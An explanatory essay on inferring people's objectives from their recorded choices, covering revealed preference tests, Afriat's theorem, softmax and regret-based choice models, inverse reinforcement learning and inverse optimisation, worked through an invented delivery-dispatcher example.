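# Inferring what people value from the choices they make

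## The problem: choices on record, no written objective

Inferring an objective from choices means working backwards from what a person did to a rule under which those actions were good ones. The rule gives better outcomes higher scores. Economists call it a utility function and machine-learning researchers call it a reward function. Planners usually count what they want less of, so they use a cost function, which is an objective with the sign reversed. The person may be a factory planner, a doctor, a delivery driver or a shopper. Each leaves a long record of decisions but no document stating what the decisions were for.

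The idea has two origins. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought utility had been discredited as a psychological concept, proposed starting from purchases instead. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) summarize it in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, a shopper who takes one basket of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the basket taken. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the corresponding problem for sequences of actions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which is to find the reward function that a given optimal behaviour maximizes.

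### Why nobody has written the objective down

A human planner can work for decades without stating an objective, but optimisation software needs one because it searches for the plan with the best score, and somebody has to supply the scoring rule. So companies tend to discover that their planners' objective was never stated when they install the software and staff start changing the plans it produces.

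Planners and drivers often change the routes that software gives them. Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2021) observed in *Learn-n-Route* that route planners usually modify the software's plan or adapt an old plan that worked. In log transport, planners rarely run the optimised plan unchanged, according to Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026) in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling*. Amazon has acknowledged, in a statement reproduced in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021), that its delivery drivers frequently leave the computed route because they know which roads are hard to navigate, when traffic is bad and where they can park.

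The scoring rule is hard to correct because the right one is often unknown. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study done with planners at the chemical company Dow, gives five reasons for this. Some costs are hidden, such as the effect of wear and tear on a plant's reliability. Planners allow for uncertainty in future demand, but the model does not. Goals such as low cost, high throughput and satisfied customers compete, and it is unclear which takes priority. A decision at one plant affects others in the supply network. Sometimes the information is missing because nobody documented it.

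Better record-keeping would fix the last of these. Competing goals are harder to deal with, since there may be no recorded number for how much each goal matters. When the researchers interviewed a Dow planner, they had little trouble listing things planners might care about, but they could not find out how much each item counted against the others. This situation is common, and much of the work on inferring objectives starts with a known list of goals and tries to work out their relative weights.

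Often the factors behind a choice are only partly known too. Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) note in *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* that expert drivers leave the shortest route to find good parking or to avoid narrow streets and slow traffic. Canoy and colleagues add other factors, such as the best places for a lunch break, which customers are best served early, and which drivers can take on a few extra stops. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. He started from the idea that "we can know more than we can tell", a line from his book *The Tacit Dimension*, according to the article *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*.

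Changes to a plan can reflect expertise, accidents or errors, and these are not labelled in the record of decisions. Abdellaoui and colleagues distinguish the unwritten rules that planners apply day after day from one-off responses to a closed road or a broken machine. They also note that planners make changes under time pressure and without seeing the whole plan, so a change can make the plan worse by the planner's own standards.

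### A dispatcher and two routes

A small invented example shows what can be got out of such a trail. Each morning a dispatcher chooses one of two routes for a delivery van. Suppose that only two aspects of a route matter to the dispatcher, its length and the number of stops where parking is hard, and that the dispatcher's cost is

cost = kilometres + *w* × hard-to-park stops.

Kilometres and hard stops are the features, the measurable aspects of an option. The number *w* is a weight, which sets how much a feature counts in the objective. Length can have a weight of 1 because multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of routes. This makes *w* the number of extra kilometres the dispatcher would accept to avoid one hard stop. The weighted sum is a real assumption, but a standard one. Abbeel and Ng made it in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement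 Learning* for tasks such as driving, where it is difficult to write down how the various things a driver wants trade off.

Here are two mornings.

| | Route A | Route B | Dispatcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 40 km, 3 hard stops | 46 km, 1 hard stop | B |
| Day 2 | 40 km, 2 hard stops | 50 km, 1 hard stop | A |

On day 1 route A costs 40 + 3*w* and route B costs 46 + *w*. If the dispatcher took the cheaper route, then

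46 + *w* ≤ 40 + 3*w*, so 6 ≤ 2*w*, so *w* ≥ 3.

In words, the dispatcher accepted six more kilometres to get rid of two hard stops, so a hard stop must be worth at least three kilometres. On day 2 the dispatcher turned down a detour of ten kilometres that would have removed one hard stop:

40 + 2*w* ≤ 50 + *w*, so *w* ≤ 10.

Together, the two choices put *w* between 3 and 10 kilometres per hard stop, without anyone asking the dispatcher anything. Neither choice alone would have given both a lower and an upper bound.

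The calculation depends on the choice set, the options open at the moment of choice. Suppose that roadworks had closed route A on day 1. The dispatcher would then have taken B whatever the value of *w*, so we would know only that *w* is at most 10. Anyone reading the record without knowing about the roadworks would still infer a lower limit of 3. This is a practical worry because the unwritten rules in log transport also exclude plans that the software counts as possible.

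It depends equally on a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's objective and beliefs lead to their choices. This example uses the simplest model, in which the dispatcher always picks the cheaper route. If the dispatcher was half asleep on day 2, they might have picked A by accident, and that choice would then not support the upper limit of 10.

### When one choice leads to the next

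The dispatcher settles a whole route at once. A driver decides again at every stop, and each decision changes what is possible afterwards. The usual description of such a situation is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. There are states (where the van is, what time it is, which parcels are left) and actions (which stop to drive to next). Transition probabilities say how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action, so that traffic can delay the van on some days and not on others. A reward scores each step. Finally a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one, so that the total is

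*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. Anything from earlier in the day that still matters, such as how long the driver has been at the wheel, has to be part of the state.

We can express the dispatcher's objective by setting the reward for each leg to the negative of its length in kilometres, minus a further *w* if the leg ends at a hard stop. With no discounting (γ = 1), the rewards over a whole route add up to the negative of the dispatcher's cost.

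A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each possible action, to every situation. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and actions, such as one driver's trips on a Tuesday. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and a program searches for a policy that collects as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from demonstrations.

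### Copying, inferring or asking

Someone who wants software to plan as the dispatcher does could also have it copy the dispatcher's choices without working out the dispatcher's objective. This method, called behavioural cloning, trains the software to predict a person's action from the situation. It may be enough if future mornings resemble those in the log.

Copying past choices can fail on a morning unlike those on record. Suppose that on day 3 route A is 40 km with 5 hard stops and route B is 50 km with 1. A copying program that compared only distances would treat day 3 the same as day 2, when the dispatcher refused ten extra kilometres, and would pick A. The inferred objective favours B. It gives route A a total of 40 + 5*w* and route B a total of 50 + *w*, so B has the lower total whenever *w* is above 2.5. The first two mornings already show that *w* is at least 3, so its exact value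 is not needed.

A copying program with a longer log and better-chosen features might also get day 3 right. Still, the example shows what people hope to gain from an objective. It is compact, since one number here replaces a table of situations and responses. It also gives guidance where the log has no precedent. If the city builds loading bays and a hard stop becomes an easy one, the planner updates the count of hard stops and applies the same formula, while a copied policy keeps avoiding a street where stopping is now easy. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function, rather than the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

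That holds for the right reward function, but an objective inferred from a few choices may not settle a new case. If day 4 offers 40 km with 2 hard stops or 46 km with 1, the answer depends on whether *w* is above 6, and anything from 3 to 10 is still possible. Worse, the objective may leave out a feature the dispatcher cares about, and then it gives definite but unfounded advice on new mornings.

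The obvious alternative is to ask people what they value. How well that works depends on whether they know how much weight they give each attribute of an option, and the evidence is mixed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between pairs of options that differed on nine attributes, then reported how much each attribute had counted. The researchers also estimated the weights from the choices. The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of rental homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Around half the people in the homes studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

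*Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports much less encouraging results. Participants chose among hypothetical schools and then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. Across four studies, the average correlation between stated and revealed weights ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the stated weights predicted a different school in 16 to 21% of decisions. Measurement explains only part of the shortfall, because in the first study simulated choosers with perfect knowledge of their own weights reached 0.79, while real participants reached 0.52.

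The two sets of figures measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues compared attributes within one person, so participants scored well if they knew which attributes had mattered most. Cash and Oppenheimer compared people on one attribute at a time, such as graduation rates, so scores were good only if people who claimed to care more about that attribute than others did had also given it more weight. The dispatcher's employer needs an exchange rate between kilometres and parking, which neither comparison quite provides. Both studies also questioned people soon after the choices, about attributes that the researchers had listed. It is harder for a dispatcher to look back over years of mornings and come up with the list as well. Potvin and colleagues found in 1993, in work on vehicle dispatching that Canoy and colleagues cite, that obtaining past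 solutions from planners was much easier than obtaining explicit rules.

But we can use asking and inferring to check each other. If the dispatcher says that a hard stop is worth 15 kilometres, the choice of route A on day 2 contradicts that answer, since at that rate route A would total 70 kilometres and route B 65. Either the answer is wrong or the formula is missing something.

### Value or habit

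Now suppose that every hard-to-park stop on both mornings is in the old town. The count of hard stops is then also a count of old-town stops, so the same arithmetic gives the same range, 3 to 10 kilometres, for a dispatcher who does not mind difficult parking but has steered vans away from the old town for years. The dispatcher may have started doing this while a bridge was under repair and continued long after it reopened. That would be a habit, meaning a regularity in someone's choices that persists whether or not it still serves their objective.

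Drivers tend to follow routes they use often, even when these are not the shortest or the fastest. *Probability estimation and structured output prediction for learning preferences* (2022) attributes this to their knowledge of congestion, parking and fuel stations, an explanation that may well be right for experienced drivers. But Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, studied 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai and found that couriers tended to go to the nearest stop. Their departures from the recommended order made routes and actual travel times longer than the predicted optimum, especially for inexperienced drivers, who are the least likely to be acting on local knowledge.

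The difference matters to the dispatcher when a hard stop turns up outside the old town, or when the old town gets its loading bays. If *w* measures a dislike of hard parking, the van should avoid the new stop and may return to the old town. If the dispatcher is merely used to avoiding one district, software that keeps treating every hard stop as equivalent to several extra kilometres will send the van on detours that benefit no one. The two mornings in the log fit both accounts equally well, so we can't tell from them whether *w* reflects something the dispatcher values or only a habit of staying out of one part of the city.

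## From single choices to preferences: consistency tests and noisy choice models

The range of 3 to 10 kilometres for *w* assumes that the dispatcher's choices follow a stable objective and that the dispatcher never makes mistakes. Economists can test the first assumption using only the choices themselves. They relax the second by assuming that people choose the worse option with some probability.

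### Do the choices fit any ordering?

*Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys what economists have built on Samuelson's idea. Suppose that on trip *t* the shopper faces prices *p*ₜ and buys basket *x*ₜ. If another basket would have cost no more at those prices, the shopper has revealed a preference for *x*ₜ over it. If the other basket would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought that basket and spent the change on more of everything.

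Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a shopper who reveals a preference for one basket over a second must not reveal a strict preference for the second over the first on another trip. The generalised axiom extends this rule to chains of any length, so if the shopper prefers *x*₁ to *x*₂, *x*₂ to *x*₃ and so on down to the last basket, the shopper must not strictly prefer the last to *x*₁. The two axioms are equivalent with only two goods, but with three or more, a shopper can pass every pairwise check and still reveal preferences that form a cycle. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019) describes such shoppers with preference functions that need not be transitive.

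Suppose that in week 1 coffee costs €1 a packet and tea €2, and a shopper buys 1 coffee and 4 teas for €9. In week 2 coffee costs €2 and tea €1, and the shopper spends €9 again. The table shows two ways the second week might go.

| Bought in week 2 | Cost in week 2 | What it would have cost in week 1 | Week 1 basket at week 2 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 coffees, 9 teas | €9 | €18 | €6 |
| 4 coffees, 1 tea | €9 | €6 | €6 |

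The shopper who buys nine teas passes. In week 2 this shopper could have had the week 1 basket for €6, and so strictly prefers the nine teas. Nothing in week 1 contradicts that, because nine teas were then out of reach at €18. The shopper who buys four coffees fails. In week 1 this shopper turned down the coffee basket, which would have cost €6, and in week 2 turned down the tea basket, which would also have cost €6. Each basket is strictly better than the other, so no objective on which more is better can fit both weeks. (Someone indifferent between all baskets could buy anything at all, which is why the test has to assume that more is better, or at least that the shopper is never completely satisfied.)

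Any shopper with a consistent objective will obviously pass. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse: whenever a finite set of purchases satisfies the generalised axiom, some utility function explains all of them. The proof goes through a set of inequalities. The purchases satisfy the axiom exactly when there are numbers *u*ₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each per trip, such that for every pair of trips *s* and *t*

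*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + λₜ *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ).

The last part, *p*ₜ · (*x*ₛ − *x*ₜ), is how much more basket *s* would have cost than basket *t* at the prices of trip *t*. We can read *u*ₜ as the score of basket *t* and λₜ as what one more euro was worth on that trip. The inequality then means that the score of basket *s* can exceed the score of basket *t* by at most what the extra cost was worth.

For the shopper with nine teas, the two inequalities are

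*u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + 9λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3λ₂.

Setting both λ's to 1, *u*₁ to 0 and *u*₂ to 5 satisfies them. For the shopper with four coffees they are

*u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ − 3λ₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ − 3λ₂.

Adding these gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λ's are positive.

The numbers also yield a utility function. For each trip, take the expression on the right of the inequality, put a general basket in place of *x*ₛ, and then take the smallest of the results. For the tea buyer this gives

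utility = the smaller of (coffees + 2 × teas − 9) and (2 × coffees + teas − 4).

In week 1 the basket the shopper bought scores 0, and no basket the shopper could afford scores higher. In week 2 nine teas score 5, and again no affordable basket scores higher. A computer can find such numbers, or establish that there are none, by linear programming, a standard method for problems made of linear inequalities. With *N* trips there are 2*N* unknowns and about *N*² constraints. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) gives this count and applies the same test to radar, with a drone's manoeuvres in place of prices and the radar's settings in place of purchases, to check whether the radar is maximizing anything.

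The result is weaker than it looks because many utility functions fit the same choices. A value of 4 for *u*₂ would have worked as well as 5, since the tea basket only has to rank higher. Any increasing transformation of a utility function that fits will also fit, so Krishnamurthy recommends working with the whole set of functions that fit rather than one estimate. The theorem also guarantees that if any such utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a continuous and concave one (one with diminishing returns) fits too, so no finite record can refute diminishing returns.

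A dispatcher has a list of routes and no prices, but the same reasoning works if we assume that fewer kilometres and fewer hard stops are both better. On day 1 the dispatcher chose 46 km with 1 hard stop over 40 km with 3. Suppose that a month later the dispatcher chooses 41 km with 3 hard stops over 45 km with 1. The rejected route is better than the one chosen on day 1, and the chosen route is worse than the one rejected on day 1, so the two choices contradict each other however the dispatcher weighs hard stops against distance. The weighted sum is a stricter assumption, so it is easier to refute. For example, a single choice that requires *w* to be above 10 would contradict day 2.

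### How inconsistent people are

One slip in a thousand purchases is enough to fail the generalised axiom, so economists usually measure the size of the failure. Afriat's efficiency index does this on a scale from 0 to 1. Economists shrink every budget to a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent and count a basket as affordable only if it fits the shrunken budget. The index is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. The shopper with four coffees spent €9 each week and each time turned down a basket costing €6. The contradiction disappears when the budgets shrink to €6, so this shopper scores 6/9, or 0.67. A shopper with no contradictions scores 1.

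Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, used the index in an experiment in the Netherlands with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. In each of 25 rounds, participants divided points between two accounts along a new computer-drawn line that set the exchange rate between them. One of the accounts, picked at random with equal odds, would pay out 25 cents per point. The average score was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's contradictions. Among participants, 22.8% had no contradictions and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a commonly suggested threshold.

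For comparison, simulated participants who picked points on the lines at random averaged 0.659, and only about 5% of them scored above 0.925, a level that more than half of the real participants exceeded. So most people in the study chose far from randomly, but not with perfect consistency. Older participants scored 5.1 percentage points lower than young ones, and low earners 3.3 points lower than high earners. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, even after adjustment for income and education. That suggests the index captures something about how people decide outside the experiment, although a correlation in a few hundred households with self-reported wealth can't show that consistency made anyone richer.

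A high score may mean little, however. If prices never change and the shopper's income rises every year, each new basket was unaffordable in all earlier years, so no contradiction is possible and even a shopper who bought at random would score 1. The dispatcher's two mornings are nearly as weak a test, because no route appears on both days. Without assumptions about kilometres and parking, the two choices could not contradict each other. The test is informative only when the choice sets overlap enough that a person without a stable objective would probably contradict themselves. In the Dutch experiment, the budget lines crossed so often that all 25,000 simulated random choosers had contradictions.

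Consistency also doesn't make an objective sensible. A participant who puts every point in the same account in all 25 rounds scores a perfect 1, because the choices fit someone who cares only about that account, even though both accounts have equal odds. When that account is the more expensive one, putting everything in the other would give the same chance of a larger payout. Someone who understood the odds should treat the accounts alike, so Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and scored the combined set. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. They also point out that people may be consistent only because they use a simple rule to avoid a hard calculation, and then the ordering their choices reveal may not be their own.

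### Choosing the better option most of the time

The efficiency index measures how bad the contradictions are but does not predict the next choice. A softmax choice model does, by giving each option a probability that rises with its value. The psychologist Duncan Luce derived a version of it in 1959 from the condition that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. Under this condition, each option has a positive number, and the probability of choosing it is that number divided by the sum for all available options.

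The economist Daniel McFadden gave the model an economic basis in the 1970s with random utility theory. Suppose that option *i* has value *v*ᵢ, but that when choosing, the person acts on *v*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢ, where *ε*ᵢ is a random disturbance. The person always picks the option with the largest total, but an observer who can't see the disturbances can only assign probabilities to the options. McFadden assumed that the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a disturbance below *z* is exp(−exp(−β*z*)). When β is larger, the disturbances tend to be smaller.

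The rest is a short calculation. Option *i* wins if every other option *j* has a disturbance below *v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ + ε*ᵢ*. For a given value *z* of ε*ᵢ*, the probability of this is the product of the Gumbel formulas for all the others. Now average over *z*, using the Gumbel density β exp(−β*z*) exp(−exp(−β*z*)). Substituting *y* = exp(−β*z*) turns the average into the integral of exp(−*yS*) for *y* from 0 to infinity, where *S* is the sum of exp(β(*v*ⱼ − *v*ᵢ)) over all options, *i* included. That integral is 1/*S*, and so

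P(*i*) = exp(β*v*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*v*ⱼ).

With two options, the probability of choosing option *i* over option *j* depends only on the difference between their values: P(*i*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ))). Statisticians call this form the Bradley–Terry model of pairwise comparison.

For the dispatcher, value is the negative of cost. Take *w* = 5 and β = 0.5 per kilometre. On day 1, route A costs 40 + 15 = 55 and route B costs 46 + 5 = 51, so B is better by 4 km. The probability of choosing B is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88. A dispatcher with exactly these values would take A about one time in eight.

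β is often called the rationality parameter, but the derivation doesn't require anyone to be irrational. The disturbances may be slips of attention. They may equally be good reasons that the log omits, such as a street market on the shorter route. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a third reading in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, where the softmax formula describes someone who settles for an option that is good enough on average, and about whom the observer assumes nothing further. All three readings treat the departures from the best option as patternless. Systematic errors, such as always underestimating traffic, break that assumption.

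### Estimating weights from noisy choices

With a softmax choice model, no value of *w* is impossible, but some make the record much less likely than others. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. On day 1 route B's utility exceeds route A's by 2*w* − 6, and on day 2 route A's exceeds route B's by 10 − *w*. With β held at 0.5, the probabilities are as follows.

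| *w* | B on day 1 | A on day 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 5.8 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The best estimate of *w* is about 5.8. At the old limits of 3 and 10, the likelihood has dropped by a bit under half. Two choices can't narrow the estimate much further, but a few hundred would produce a sharp peak, and one choice made half-asleep one morning would barely move it. Under the strict inequalities, that same choice could have ruled out every value of *w*.

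We hold β fixed because we can't estimate it from these two mornings. Any *w* strictly between 3 and 10 fits both choices, so raising β pushes their joint probability toward 1, and the likelihood has no peak. To estimate how noisy the dispatcher is, we would need some choices that go against the best-fitting *w*.

Another limit remains however long the record gets. Suppose we write the cost as *a* × kilometres + *b* × hard stops, instead of setting the weight on kilometres to 1. The probabilities then depend only on the products β*a* and β*b*. Doubling both weights and halving β leaves these unchanged, so the data can't determine β, *a* and *b* separately. For this reason, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) set β to 1 in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, so the size of the rewards alone determines how strongly choices respond to them. This limit doesn't affect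 the ratio *b*/*a*, which is *w*, but it does affect comparisons between people. If one dispatcher's choices respond twice as strongly as another's to every kilometre and every hard stop, the first may care twice as much or may just be more careful, and we can't tell which from the choices.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's condition, that the odds between two options don't depend on the others, has a well-known counterexample. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. We would sensibly expect the commuter to still drive half the time and split the other half between the buses. The softmax choice model instead gives each option a third, which means that adding the red bus reduces driving. The model makes this mistake because it assumes that the disturbances affecting each option are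 independent, when whatever puts the commuter off one bus, such as rain at the stop, applies to the other too.

This can distort an inferred objective. Suppose the dispatcher's software lists route A twice on day 1, with the two versions differing only in which side of a block the van passes. At *w* = 5 and β = 0.5, the model's probability for B drops from 0.88 to 0.79. A real dispatcher would ignore the duplicate and keep choosing B on 88% of such mornings. To match that rate, the fitting program has to raise *w* to about 5.7, although the dispatcher's attitude to parking hasn't changed. McFadden and others developed nested models to deal with this, in which similar options share part of their disturbance, but someone has to decide which options are similar. When the options are whole journeys, there may be thousands of near-duplicates.

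### Other kinds of behaviour as choices

People reveal what they want in ways other than picking from a list. Jeon and colleagues showed that many of these fit the same formula once we specify which options the person was choosing from and translate each option into behaviour that an objective can score.

| What the person does | Options | What the objective scores |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two routes on a screen | Those two routes | Each route as shown |
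| Demonstrates a route by driving it | Every route the person could have driven | Each complete route |
| Corrects a moving robot by pushing it | Every push the person could have given | The planned motion, smoothly bent to fit the push |
| Switches the robot off | Switching off or leaving it alone | Stopping at that point, or the planned motion |

In each case, the probability of what the person did is the exponential of its reward scaled by β, divided by the sum of these exponentials over all the options. If β is extremely large, the person almost certainly picks the best option, and the formula reduces to inequalities like those that put *w* between 3 and 10.

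How much we can learn from each act depends on the choice set. If the objective is a weighted sum, one comparison divides the space of possible weights in two. A demonstration can divide it many times, because the route driven has to do well against every alternative, and a driver with ten stops can visit them in more than 3.6 million orders. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug in it. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal shows whether the person minds the rug, but not whether the goal matters. A correction doesn't show this either, because the corrected path still ends at the goal however the person pushes. A demonstration does show that the goal matters, because the person could have walked somewhere else.

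That extra information depends on knowing which options the driver considered. In a comparison everyone can see the options, but in a demonstration the observer has to assume them, and the driver may never have considered most of the 3.6 million orders. If the driver thought of only four and chose the best, an observer who assumed the full set would conclude that the driver was either careless or attached to something odd about that order. The roadworks on route A caused the same kind of error with only two options.

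The shared formula also lets a program combine evidence. If the person's acts are independent given the objective, the program can multiply their probabilities, using a different β for each type of act. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative to request early on, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning.

### Do people compare totals or decisions?

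All this leaves open what people look at when they compare two stretches of behaviour. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people also notice where each clip starts and ends, and propose regret as the quantity being compared. For a task without chance events,

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward during the clip + best total possible from the end).

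Suppose a van loses 1 point for every block it drives and starts 6 blocks from its destination, so the best possible total is −6. In one clip it drives two blocks towards the destination. It collects −2 and can still finish the trip for another −4, so its regret is 0. In the other clip it drives two blocks away. It also collects −2, but finishing the trip now adds at best −8, so its regret is 4. The summed rewards in the two clips are equal, so the standard model predicts an even split. With β at 1, the regret model gives the first clip a 98% probability of being preferred, and few people would probably disagree with that preference.

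The choice of model affects what software can learn. If we add 2 points to the reward for every block, the van gains 1 point per block instead of losing 1. The sums for both clips rise by 4, and comparisons between clips of equal length stay the same. But the van now does best by driving around forever. A program that assumes people compare sums can't tell from these comparisons whether the van should ever arrive. Regret does change, because the best possible totals change.

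To see which model fits real people, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. They collected 1,812 judgements on pairs of short clips from 50 people and scored each model by its average log loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to people's answers. Coin-flipping scores 0.69, while summed reward scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. The typical probability assigned to a person's answer was therefore about 54% under summed reward and 57% under regret. Regret describes people's answers better but leaves much about them unexplained. When the researchers trained reward functions on these judgements, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often with small samples, and both models led to it with large ones.

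Judging by regret is harder for people, who have to recognise a good move when they see one, and modelling it takes more computation, because the software needs the best possible total under every candidate objective. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes what happens if people judge by regret while the software assumes they compare total rewards. The fitted numbers then measure how far each move falls short of the best one available, but the software treats them as what the person wants to accumulate.

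### What the menu tells the chooser

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected in the 1990s that consistency between choices has no meaning until we know what the person is trying to do. In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest politely takes nothing when a single apple is left in the bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. The guest isn't confused, yet these choices violate the weak axiom, because the guest prefers an apple to nothing when there is a spare and reverses that preference when there isn't.

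Menus can also carry information. Suppose the dispatcher's software lists a long motorway detour only when there has been an accident in the centre. The dispatcher never takes the detour, but its appearance is a good reason to switch from route A to route B. A softmax choice model can't accommodate this, and correlated disturbances don't help as they did with the buses. Listing the detour makes B more likely, but in any random utility model whose values and disturbances are unaffected by the menu, adding an option can't make an existing one more likely, because an existing route that is best on the longer list is also best on the shorter one.

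The standard reply is to describe the options more fully. The guest turned down "the last apple" rather than "an apple", and the dispatcher faced "route A with an accident ahead". Described this way, neither has contradicted anything. But redescription needs a limit, because if every option counts as new whenever the list changes, no two choices can ever conflict, and passing the test means nothing. A redescription should therefore be tested against other choices, like any other feature. If accidents explain the dispatcher's switch, then B should also become more common on days when the radio reports an accident and the software lists no detour. I expect most menu effects in planning to be of this kind, where the list indicates a fact that somebody could have recorded.

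### What the chooser believed

The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a more general objection in his book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). People choose among options as they understand them, so their choices depend on both their preferences and their beliefs. An observer can therefore infer a person's preference from a choice only by already knowing that person's beliefs.

Suppose a loading bay has opened on route A, so one morning's log lists A at 40 km and B at 46 km, each with 1 hard stop. The dispatcher hasn't heard about the bay, thinks A still has 3 hard stops, and picks B. By the logged numbers, B is six kilometres longer with no fewer hard stops, so no value of *w* can make it the better choice. In a softmax choice model, the choice would count as noise and lower the estimate of β. But given what the dispatcher believed, the choice was sensible and implies, as on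 day 1, that *w* is at least 3.

One answer, close in spirit to Samuelson's original proposal, is that a preference only summarizes what someone chooses, so it doesn't involve beliefs. That may be enough to predict the dispatcher's next choice while the dispatcher's information stays the same. But a planner who knows about the loading bay and wants to serve the dispatcher's ends better than the dispatcher could needs to separate what the dispatcher wants from what the dispatcher believed.

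Another answer is to control what people believe. Choi and colleagues told every participant the odds and showed them every available allocation, which removes most of the doubt about what people thought they were choosing. Daily records offer no such control, but the framework of Jeon and colleagues can still account for beliefs. It scores each option by the behaviour the option leads to, and an observer can use the behaviour the person expected instead of what actually happened. The formula stays the same, but the observer then needs evidence of what the person expected, which the choices alone may not provide.

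## Recovering the weights behind a finished plan

We could work out what the dispatcher's choice implied by comparing it with the one other route on the screen. A factory planner's schedule has too many alternatives to compare this way, and nobody has listed them. Inverse optimisation instead describes the choice set with constraints, such as the capacity of a machine. It then searches for an objective under which the recorded schedule was the best, or nearly the best, that the constraints allowed.

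### The forward problem and its inverse

The search needs a forward problem, which is the planning problem that researchers assume the planner was solving. In its most common form, the planner picks the plan *x* that

minimises *c* · *x*, subject to *A*(*u*) *x* ≤ *b*(*u*).

The plan *x* is a long list of numbers, one of which might record whether the plant makes product 3 in hour 12. The letter *u* stands for the planner's circumstances that day, such as orders and stock levels. The inequalities express physical limits and business rules, which researchers usually know. They don't know the costs *c*, or know all but a few weights in them. Inverse optimisation computes *c* from *x*, the reverse of what ordinary planning software does.

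A survey by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), *Inverse Optimization*, uses the term inverse-feasible set for all the weights that make an observed plan exactly optimal. A set of weights belongs to it if

*c* · *x̂* ≤ *c* · *x* for every feasible plan *x*,

where *x̂* is the plan on record. For the dispatcher's day 1 the set is every *w* from 3 upwards, for day 2 it is every *w* up to 10, and the range of 3 to 10 is their overlap. With several unknown weights, the inequalities usually leave a whole cone of compatible objectives. They always admit the useless answer that every weight is zero, so researchers have to exclude it, for instance by fixing one weight at 1, as we did with kilometres.

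When all the quantities in a plan can vary continuously, the plan is optimal only if constraints at their limit block every change that would reduce the cost. The costs must therefore be a combination of those constraints, with no negative multipliers. Ahuja and Orlin used this fact in 2001 to turn the inverse of a linear program into another linear program. The method fails for most schedules and routes because they involve yes-or-no choices, such as whether a batch runs or whether a van drives from one stop to the next.

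### How far a plan falls short

Early work looked for weights that made the observed plan exactly optimal. With dozens of plans from real people there may be no such weights, so researchers need a measure of misfit. One candidate is the distance between the plans on record and the plans that the weights would produce. Another is the suboptimality loss, which measures the gap in cost instead:

Δᵢ(θ) = *c*(*u*ᵢ; θ) · *x*ᵢ − min *c*(*u*ᵢ; θ) · *x*, with the minimum taken over all feasible plans *x*.

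Here θ stands for the unknown weights and *x*ᵢ for the plan made in circumstances *u*ᵢ. The loss measures how much worse the plan is, under those weights, than the best one available, so it is zero if the plan was optimal.

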